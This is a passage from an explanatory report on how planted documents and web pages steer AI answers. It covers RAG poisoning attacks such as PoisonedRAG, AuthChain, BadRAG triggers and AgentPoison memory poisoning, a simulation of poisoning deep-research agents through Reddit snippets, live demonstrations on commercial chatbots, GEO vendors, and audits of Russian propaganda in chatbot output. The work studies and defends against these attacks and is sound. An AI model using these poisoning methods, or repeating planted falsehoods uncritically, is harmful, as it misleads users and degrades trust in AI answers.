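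The ToxicRAG test on MS-MARCO is more informative because its 9,139 genuine passages far outnumbered the 100 planted ones. The retriever returned a planted document for 66% of questions. If the attack can succeed only when the retriever returns the document planted for that question, the models must have adopted its claim in over 90% of those cases. So ToxicRAG documents appear very persuasive but harder to retrieve than PoisonedRAG passages, which the same retriever returned for 88% of questions.

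ToxicRAG's lead over its competitors is less certain. Llama 3 8B appears twice in the results with what looks like the same set-up, but ToxicRAG's success rate on Natural Questions is 88% in one place and 71% in the other. The success rates also differ by 10 points on HotpotQA and 6 on MS-MARCO. Each result comes from a single run, and differences of that size could easily reverse a lead of a few points.

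### Shifting opinion on a whole topic

All the attacks above target factual questions with one right answer. But many people also ask an assistant what to think about a policy, a company or a treatment, and an attacker may care more about the general slant of those answers than about any one fact. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets opinions across a topic. Xu and colleagues group it with FlippedRAG, which also steers the stance of the answers.

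The two conditions still apply, but retrieval is harder because the planted documents have to rank well for many related questions, including ones the attacker never thought of. Persuasion may be easier, because an opinion question often has no settled answer for the model to recall, and the documents don't have to be false. An attacker could push accurate articles that favour medicine B to the top of the results and crowd out equally accurate articles about its side effects.

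Success is also harder to define. Researchers have to score the stance of each answer with and without the planted documents and compare the two. If 40 of 100 answers favour medicine B before the attack and 65 do afterwards, the attack has raised that share by 25 percentage points, and reporting "65% success" would be misleading. Success rates from PoisonedRAG or AuthChain can't replace this measurement, and *One Shot Dominance* leaves open how well its method would work on open-ended questions.

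Xu and colleagues describe other ways to target questions the attacker can't predict. GASLITE makes planted text rank highly for unseen questions about a chosen concept, UniC-RAG groups many different questions and writes a small set of texts to cover them, and MIRAGE generates likely users and the questions they might ask. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 target unknown future questions or try to extract as much of a collection as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers address threats that broad, so operators have far less research to draw on than they do for attacks on known questions.

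### Triggers in collections and agent memory

An attacker can also write a planted document so that the system retrieves it only when a question contains a chosen trigger. The document's embedding is close to the embeddings of questions that contain the trigger and far from those of other questions. This resembles a backdoor but doesn't require training the model. BadRAG, one of the attacks in the survey, uses natural topics or phrases as triggers.

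Random testing easily misses such a document. Suppose the trigger is the name of medicine B, and 1 question in 200 mentions it. An auditor who tries 100 random questions has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never mentioning the name and so seeing only normal answers. Testing by subject works better if the auditor thinks of the right subject.

Phantom combines a trigger with a command. Xu and colleagues classify it as poisoning because the attacker must first insert a document into the collection. It is also a prompt injection, because the document contains malicious instructions that reach the model once the retriever returns it, and deleting those instructions would disable much of the attack. A filter that detects commands is therefore more likely to stop Phantom than to stop AuthChain.

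AgentPoison plants its records in the memory of an AI agent. The product formula applies here too, with a harmful action in place of a false answer. The memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, described earlier, provide both factors for recent models. Multiplying their retrieval rates for conversations on the same subject by the rates at which retrieved memories influenced behaviour gives a rough range of 38 to 81%.

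Someone who supplies the retriever can implant a trigger in it instead, because retrievers are also trained models. Several attacks in the survey fine-tune a retriever so that a chosen phrase brings up the attacker's documents. Cleaning the document collection wouldn't remove this trigger.

### How far do the laboratory results carry over?

The main objection to this research is that the experimenters insert the documents themselves. An attack's full chance of success includes a third factor, the probability that the planted document gets into the collection and stays there, which is 1 in all of these experiments. If a company's reviewers stopped nine out of ten planted documents, AuthChain's 84% would fall to 8.4%.

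Zou and colleagues defend the assumption of write access for open collections. They cite research estimating that an attacker could edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and add that anyone can publish a website and that insiders can write to private collections. This defence is reasonable for a system that indexes public pages, though it doesn't show how long a false edit would survive. It is much weaker for a hospital's reviewed guidelines. The newer laboratory results don't resolve this, since Lu and colleagues also assume write access and don't study whether attackers could get it in real systems. The next section covers tests on live web search, which provide more direct evidence.

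Critics also object that these attacks were tested on small collections. This is a fair criticism of ToxicRAG, whose largest experiment used 100,000 genuine HotpotQA passages, far fewer than the full set. But PoisonedRAG and AuthChain used the datasets' full collections, and PoisonedRAG also succeeded in 94 to 100% of cases on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A larger collection protects a system only if it contains more good passages about the question.

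The attacks mostly assume that the attacker knows the question, but not necessarily its exact wording. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions, AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six points, and on HotpotQA it often rose slightly. Three rounds of related discussion before the question had a larger effect, reducing AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%. The researchers suspect that the earlier turns supplied evidence for the right answer. Most published rates come from single questions with no preceding conversation, so they may overstate the risk to someone in a long conversation.

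More elaborate systems also resist somewhat better. *PoisonedRAG* succeeded in 73 to 87% of cases against Self-RAG, which trains the model to judge when retrieved text is useful, and in 74 to 78% against CRAG, which checks retrieved passages for quality. Both mainly check for relevance, and attackers write planted passages to be relevant. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, the success rate was 52 to 72%.

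The age of the models is a more serious limitation. PoisonedRAG's original targets are long out of date, and the 2026 re-run by Munir and colleagues still relied mainly on GPT-3.5. AuthChain's results on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 partly address this. AuthChain succeeded against GPT-4o in 81 to 88% of cases. A single PoisonedRAG passage worked less often on GPT-4o (25 to 54%) than on GPT-3.5 (47 to 69%). Better models might therefore resist crude falsehoods, although DeepSeek-V3 did no better than GPT-3.5, at 57 to 67%.

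The DeepSeek-V3 version in that test, from March 2025, is the newest large model in any of these experiments on planted factual documents. ToxicRAG is more recent, but the models it targets have only 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a leading commercial system. A current model that checks sources and searches again when documents conflict could do much better. It would still have trouble with a false claim about a recent event, because its training data would contain nothing that contradicts the planted page.

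## Can planted web pages change what public AI search tools say?

Planted web pages can change what public AI search tools say, at least on topics that few reliable pages cover and in answers that list products or places. The evidence comes from one large simulation and two demonstrations on live AI products. None of it shows a planted page overturning a well-established fact.

The simulation tested deep-research agents, AI systems that split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. OpenAI and Google both sell one. An attacker can't predict the agent's searches, and can't add a document directly to a search engine's index the way the experimenters in the previous section added documents to their own collections. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attacker who gets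 around both obstacles by adding a sentence to a page that the agents already tend to read, such as a Reddit thread.

### The pages that keep coming back

The researchers ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch. All three agents searched Google through a paid service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model.

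Sites where users write the content supplied 17 to 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved. Reddit accounted for 54 to 71% of the addresses from these sites, and YouTube and Facebook for most of the rest. Wikipedia, which the paper's abstract singles out alongside Reddit, made up only 6 to 9% even when combined with four other platforms.

The most useful pages for an attacker turn up for several questions on the same topic. STORM retrieved 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and each agent retrieved at least one in 10 or more of the 11 topic clusters. The Comcast cluster had the most (48 for STORM), while the cluster on weight-loss supplements had at most one for any agent. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, so a single comment on one of them could reach both agents.

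The researchers chose topics where people rely on community advice and where someone could gain from manipulation, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of web searches.

### Thirteen words in a search result

The researchers put a program between each agent and the search engine, so they didn't have to post anything on the real web. Whenever the results included the chosen page, the program added a planted sentence of about 13 words to that page's snippet, the short extract shown with a search result. Otherwise, it changed nothing. The agents normally see only the snippet of a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks simple automated requests for the full page.

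Each sentence promoted something fictional. One recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

The researchers recorded three outcomes for each run:

- **Exposure:** the search returned the poisoned page to the agent.
- **Citation:** the report cited that page.
- **Mention:** the report named the fictional product, place or service.

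A report can cite a thread for something genuine in it and never name the invention, so citation alone doesn't mean the attack worked. With one poisoned page per topic, the results were:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, all runs | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation, exposed runs only | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
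| Mention, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Out of every 100 runs of STORM, about 76 returned the poisoned page, 55 ended in a report that cited it, and 37 ended in a report that named the invention. The detailed results show that reports named the invention in 38–51% of the runs that returned the page and in 22–37% of all runs. The abstract instead describes the 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted content.

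No report named the invention without exposure, so the product formula from the previous section applies exactly. For Co-STORM, it gives a mention rate over all runs of 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. Poisoning the three most frequent pages in a cluster raised this rate to between 33% and 46%. Poisoning a whole subreddit (one of Reddit's discussion groups) raised it to 51% for STORM, but OmniThink stayed at 20% even though its exposure rose to 86%. OmniThink often drops the planted text because it keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, whereas Co-STORM saves every snippet it receives.

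Results also varied by topic. In exposed runs, the agents named a fictional alternative to AAA, the roadside-assistance company, 45 to 100% of the time, but a fictional cryptocurrency investment only 0 to 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. But figures for single topics are noisy. With a sentence of about 13 words, Co-STORM's mention rate on the Comcast questions was 41% in the main experiment and 72% in a separate test of text length.

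Several features of the simulation help the attacker. It assumes that the search engine's snippet will include the planted sentence, which may well not happen when a thread runs to a thousand words. It also assumes that moderators leave the comment up. And the model that wrote the planted text had seen 80% of the questions in each cluster, so the text probably fit them better than anything written by someone who hadn't seen them.

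In a second experiment, the researchers dropped the assumption about snippets and gave the agents complete Reddit threads. They planted a passage of about 130 words at the very end of three threads per topic, which made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved. The mention rate was still 30 to 53% in exposed runs and 18 to 31% over all runs, so the attack doesn't depend on a favorable snippet.

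After an early version of the paper received publicity, moderators of a subreddit about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to plant content there for AI tools, and the moderators changed how they moderated. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements, mostly substances with little good evidence behind them. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs and named the compound in 46, which is 10% of all runs and 46% of those in which it received the text.

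The program that scored the reports only checked for the compound's name, so a report that mentioned it didn't necessarily recommend it. But a reader who has never heard of the compound might well look it up and buy something sold under that name.

### What could the researchers learn about commercial agents?

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Both search from their companies' servers, so an outsider can't alter the results on the way to the model. The only alternative was to post false text on real sites and wait for search engines to index it, which the researchers considered unethical because it would have misled real people.

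In the commercial agents' answers to the same 176 questions, user-written sites accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's agent. Gemini cited 102 of the user-written pages for more than one question in a cluster. One YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, Comcast's internet service, appeared in its answers to 19 questions.

Gemini is therefore exposed in the same way as the open-source agents, though nobody has measured how often it would repeat a planted sentence. OpenAI's agent looks much safer on this measure, but it could have read Reddit threads without citing them. The paper also cites Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that 7 to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to modify.

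The simulation probably differs most from current products in its use of GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model might check whether an unfamiliar restaurant or supplement appears anywhere else before recommending it. The live demonstrations give some idea of whether commercial tools do this, but they also predate the latest models.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested commercial tools with a single false page. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He put himself first and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

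Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating his text almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated the claim too. Anthropic's Claude did not, but it may just have been slower to find the page.

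The effect on the original question didn't last. When Gizmodo asked Google later, the AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT's first answer no longer named Germain, and when pressed for real information, it described his claim as misleading or humorous. His story had been widely covered by then, so the tools could draw on many pages debunking it. The correction is therefore weak evidence about whether they would detect a false page that nobody had exposed.

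Germain also wrote a page about made-up traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched Google for them during the interview, the AI Overview presented the officers as real.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title by publishing an article that gave it to her after a supposedly later contest in Paris, but the tool she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to debunk it. If he's right, a second planted page can fail even on a trivial topic once a few other pages cover it.

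### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster CCTV staged a more commercial demonstration for its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”* reproduces the broadcaster's account. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and entered details of an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles with fake user feedback and ratings. The articles included even his most absurd claims, such as "quantum entanglement sensing".

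The demonstration had two parts:

1. The program published two of the articles on accounts the insider had set up. Two hours later he asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older users and people interested in health. It had used one of the articles as its source.
2. Over three days the program published 11 more pieces: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. The insider then asked for smart health wristbands in general, without naming the product. Two chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top.

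The broadcast didn't name either chatbot, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*. It is also unclear how many the insider tried, because TechRepublic describes him asking two chatbots and fooling both, while the broadcaster's account gives no total. That account also omits how many times he asked each one, so the demonstration can't provide a success rate.

The companies' responses don't settle which tools were affected. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said such systems hadn't affected its chatbot Doubao, and that Alibaba said they hadn't affected the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. But the attack can work without affecting a model's reasoning, because it changes the pages the model reasons from.

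China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes this kind of manipulation as embedding hidden instructions. But the broadcaster's account of the Apollo-9 case mentions only false promotional articles, so by the test given earlier the case is data poisoning, not prompt injection.

China Media Project also warns that the broadcast was part of a wider official campaign in which state media linked AI poisoning to ideological threats, which is a reason to be careful with the broadcaster's framing and choice of examples. The main finding is still plausible, since Germain got a similar result from other tools using a single web page.

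### Does this work on well-covered topics?

The hot-dog question was a data void. Hardly anyone had searched for the subject, so Germain's page had almost no competition. The first Apollo-9 question was a more extreme case, because no honest page about an invented product could exist. Both examples show that a search tool may repeat the only source it finds without warning the user that it is the only one. They don't show what happens when good sources disagree with the planted page.

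The second Apollo-9 question provides stronger evidence, because the fake wristband reached the top recommendations even though plenty of genuine pages compare smart wristbands. This was a single televised demonstration, but the Cornell results show a similar effect for antivirus software, which is also a well-covered subject. The three agents named a fictional program in 20 to 60% of exposed runs.

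In all of these cases, however, the attacker adds a name to a list, and no reliable page contradicts the addition. Even a thousand honest reviews of other wristbands wouldn't show that the Apollo-9 is fake. Trial reports, drug labels and medical reference pages would contradict a false claim that medicine B causes liver failure, and neither the simulation nor the live demonstrations tested a claim of that kind.

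Germain expects AI tools to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree. He's more worried about product recommendations, local businesses and recent news. The supplement results from the original experiment fit this view. The poisoned page never appeared in any agent's search results for questions about weight-loss supplements, and the researchers suspect that health authorities' websites dominate those results. It appeared 21.5% of the time for questions about more obscure compounds.

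Germain also found suspicious answers to ordinary commercial questions. Gizmodo reports that an AI tool called a brand of cannabis gummies "free from side effects", and that recommendations of hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and of gold investment firms came straight from the companies' press releases. These answers are more worrying than the hot-dog ones because people spend money and risk their health on them. But they're weaker evidence that the source pages changed what the tools said, because Germain didn't control those pages and nobody knows what the answers would have been without them.

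It therefore looks feasible for Medicine B's maker to get a new product onto a list of treatments for a rare condition. Getting a search tool to say that a widely used competitor is dangerous would be much harder, and would probably take much more than one page. The best evidence on that is still the laboratory work with conflicting documents.

### Where does optimisation end and deception begin?

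Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI tools retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing. In May, Google (2026) published a guide for website owners who want to appear in its AI features. The guide includes a section on common misconceptions about GEO and advice to provide valuable, unique content.

Honest and dishonest generative engine optimization (GEO) can use the same methods. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in AI answers, and they had a model rewrite their planted passages using such techniques. An honest clinic could do the same, so a page's style can't show whether it is deceptive.

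Two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, 陈 and 朱 (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (roughly, "Clarifying the boundary between GEO 'optimisation' and 'poisoning'"), propose asking whether the content is true, whether the seller spread it by proper means, whether readers can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or distorts competition. In their view, repeatedly publishing true and verifiable information isn't illegal in itself. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes similar criteria: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality.

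Suppose the maker of medicine B tries three approaches:

- It puts its full trial results on its own website in plain language. This is legitimate GEO.
- It pays for ten reviews by pharmacists who don't exist. This is deception even if every statement about the medicine is true, because readers and AI tools will treat the reviews as independent.
- It pays dozens of real writers for accurate articles about B's benefits, without disclosing the payment or mentioning side effects. No single sentence is false, but the answer that an assistant builds from these articles will be slanted.

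陈 and 朱 recognise that cases like the last are difficult. They argue that selective presentation and constant repetition can also amount to poisoning, but that a regulator would have to show that the campaign as a whole was misleading and link it to the AI tool's output.

AI answers can also make a fairly harmless page misleading. A reader who visits a company's blog and finds the company ranked first will probably allow for bias, but an assistant may repeat the ranking without mentioning that the company wrote it. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited posts like this, where companies ranked themselves first, for roughly 44% of "best of" questions. He was speaking from memory and didn't name the study, so the figure needs checking.

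Some vendors openly sell deceptive GEO. China Media Project reports that three-month subscriptions to GEO services on Chinese shopping sites cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One vendor told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients and could get a product into the top three on any AI platform. Nobody has verified the vendor's claims. The same vendor admitted that AI platforms change their systems weekly and that it has to keep publishing to hold a client's position, so the effect is less durable than the pitch suggests. The operator of the Liqing system said the method could also be used to smear a competitor.

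Some people plant falsehoods as a protest rather than to sell something, as groups on Reddit were doing in August 2026. A joke that wasn't aimed at AI tools can also end up in an answer. Google's AI Overviews, for example, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old Reddit comment.

### What Google and Chinese regulators have done

On 15 May 2026, the same day it announced its guide, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. According to Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions, the old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google into ranking content highly. The new one also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower in the results or not appear at all.

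According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change clarified the existing rules without adding new ones. Those rules prohibit mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, which describes the Liqing system well. Germain's single visible page doesn't closely match any of the listed practices, though Google reserves the right to act against any type of spam. A false comment on a popular Reddit thread is even harder to penalize, because the usual penalty applies to a site or page, and hiding the thread would also remove a lot of genuine advice. The policy also covers only Google Search, so it doesn't bind tools that use other search engines.

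China had no rules specifically about GEO when the Apollo-9 programme aired, according to Cheng, but several existing laws applied. Johnson (2026), in *Regulating AI Marketing In China*, lists the advertising, unfair-competition and consumer-protection laws, along with rules for generative AI services and recommendation algorithms.

The official response since then has been a mixture of warnings, campaigns and guidance:

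- In April the Ministry of State Security published a warning, reproduced in Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, that people were using GEO tools to mass-produce false reviews and product descriptions. It noted that AI systems can pick these up both in training and in retrieval.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a campaign against AI misuse. The gov.cn report lists AI-made disinformation and the security of training datasets among its targets.
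- On 3 June the market regulator issued a guide to enforcing the law on adverts that quote outside data, surveys or rankings. As the lawyers 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026), in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, explain, it restricts claims to be "first" or "best" in a market that the advertiser has defined very narrowly. Invented rankings like those for the Apollo-9 are a close relative of this practice.

The advertising industry wrote the most detailed rules. It published a five-part standard in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. The standard defines GEO and covers how to measure its results, what a vendor may promise in a contract, and where optimisation becomes manipulation. It is voluntary, so it mainly helps honest buyers recognise a bad vendor.

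Regulators may find it easier to act against an advertiser for publishing a fake ranking than to prove that the ranking changed AI answers. 陈 and 朱 argue that a regulator can act without proving that any AI tool cited the ranking or that any customer believed it. To show that a campaign changed AI answers, a regulator would need records of what the vendor published and when, as well as repeated tests over time, because the same question can produce different answers. 陈 and 朱 recommend that vendors and platforms keep such records. Deleting the original articles isn't enough to remove a claim from AI answers, because AI tools can still draw on copies on other sites.

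AI companies have also started to advertise their own filters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, opened its search service to outside developers on 17 October 2026 and said it would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-written pages. 寻空 (2026) welcomes the move in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* but cautions that announcing a filter doesn't mean the filter can recognise every manipulation.

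## Is state propaganda steering chatbot answers?

State propaganda gets into chatbot answers, mostly when a chatbot searches the web for a claim that few reliable outlets have covered. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In audits published since March 2025, the share of answers that repeated Russian propaganda ranged from 5% to 71%, but much of that variation comes from how the auditors chose questions and scored answers.

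Propaganda can be in a chatbot's data without changing its answers. It can also change answers without being aimed at chatbots, because governments publish propaganda for human readers too. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the propaganda is in the data, that it changes the answers, and that someone intended it to.

### The Pravda network

Most of the research concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and friendly Telegram channels. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* dates its earliest sites to 2023. The Australian university UTS (2025) counts about 182 domains across 74 countries. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports that Viginum, a French government agency, identified the network in 2024 and concluded that TigerWeb,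 a company based in Crimea, had helped set it up.

Estimates of the network's output differ widely. Nukta quotes a figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, from the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard. UTS gives a figure of about 155 stories a day, or fewer than 60,000 a year. If NewsGuard is right, the UTS figure can't cover the whole network.

The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, uses the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected strategy of flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn them in training or find them in searches. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network's operators want to shape chatbot answers, according to its April 2026 investigation, *Pravda in the pipeline*. The network's pages reach AI datasets partly because its sites make copying easy by giving crawlers a sitemap,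 a list of every page to fetch. But any publisher who wants visitors from Google does the same, so the sitemap is weak evidence of intent.

There are direct statements of intent, though not clearly from the people who run this network. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents that state the aim of shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now makes propaganda in Moscow, has said that his own websites exist to "train AI models" and have already "infected" about 35% of the world's AI. His stated aim is believable, but the percentage isn't, because no audit measures this. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

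### What the audits tested

NewsGuard started the public argument in March 2025 with *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues tested the same kind of claim a month later. They typed 13 questions into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Each time, they asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

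In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of a different source. Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, or r-FBI. It presents itself as a human-rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 answers, according to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*. The Latvian outlet Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* gives the breakdown:

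- 16.6% used r-FBI's material in a way that could help to spread it, for instance by repeating or endorsing its claims uncritically.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing that the information came from a sanctioned source.
- 52% rejected or rebutted the false claim.

The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. On contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71% of its 128.

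| Audit | Questions | Models and languages | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots; known prompts in English | Repeating the claim, possibly including answers that flagged it | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 4 chatbots; English | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 r-FBI narratives | 5 models; English, French, German | Using the material in a way that could spread it | 16.6% |
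| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models; published examples in English | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

### Why do the results differ so much?

A large part of the gap comes from how answers are scored. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town it had not captured. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI's definition counts that answer as repeating the claim, though many readers would call it a good answer.

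GDI also recorded how the models presented the claims they repeated. Claude gave 28% of them as true and Mistral 48%. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates gives a number closer to what the other studies measured:

$$0.70 \times 0.28 \approx 0.20 \qquad\qquad 0.71 \times 0.48 \approx 0.34$$

Claude stated a false or contested claim as fact in about 20% of its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%. With the 5% from the Alyukov study and the 16.6% from the Demos study, the range is now 5 to 34%, not 5 to 71%.

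NewsGuard's 33% figure might also be lower under a stricter definition. Alyukov and colleagues object that its auditors counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that simply repeated it. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish a full set of prompts or its scoring rules.

NewsGuard has also changed how it treats refusals. In its June 2024 audit, a chatbot passed if it avoided the question (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). In August 2026, Lin and Blachez (2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*) tested chatbots on pro-China falsehoods and counted a refusal as a failure to debunk. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24%. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but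 doesn't spread the falsehood, so neither figure shows how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods.

The choice of questions matters too, and the Alyukov study shows by how much, because its chatbots answered three kinds of question on the same day. Each question produced 32 answers:

| Type of question | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major outlets have debunked | 96 | 0 (0%) |
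| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The question "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" belongs to the first group, and a question about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological-weapons laboratories in Armenia belongs to the last. An auditor who asked only questions from the first group would have reported that chatbots never cite Pravda.

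But the topics alone can't explain the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33%. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as the other chatbots NewsGuard tested, its other claims, its scoring, or its question wording.

The wording of the prompts is a plausible explanation. In 2024 NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone openly trying to produce disinformation. If the 2025 audit used a similar mix, some of its "repetitions" were cases of a chatbot doing what a propagandist asked. That is a safety problem, but it's closer to a jailbreak than to poisoning, since the user wants the false text. The security blog flyingpenguin's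 *Haversack of RAG* makes a related criticism of the Demos study. It argues that the study showed that a chatbot plays along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but not that Russia had rigged websites to cause this.

Results also depend on whether the chatbot can search, because a test with search on measures retrieval and training together. Without search, a model would almost certainly have no information about a claim that Russian state media first made in July 2026, like the one about Volnoye. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave eight differently worded answers, ranging from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia held the place.

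The Demos examples include GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, which cited r-FBI when asked about the baseless story that Ukraine puts the remains of dead soldiers into meat products. OpenAI replied that this model was no longer in use and had been available only through its developer interface, never in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to treating 16.6% as a figure for ChatGPT users. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's newer models do better, and GDI's tests of more recent models from two other companies suggest that the problem remains.

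Several other widely quoted numbers count citations, not false statements:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state.
- FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) covers questions about international conflicts and counts citations of propaganda aligned with US adversaries. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes the result as 57% of responses.
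- Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give EU users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That is a test of compliance with sanctions.

A chatbot's citations can direct users to propaganda even when its answer is correct. One chatbot in NewsGuard's 2025 audit correctly denied that Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Greece, but linked to three Pravda articles that said he had. Espreso reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, though this was a small part of those sites' traffic.

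None of these audits estimates how often an ordinary user encounters propaganda. The auditors started from claims they knew to be false or sources they distrusted, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask about these topics. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregate data on real use, which would help a lot.

### Grooming or data voids?

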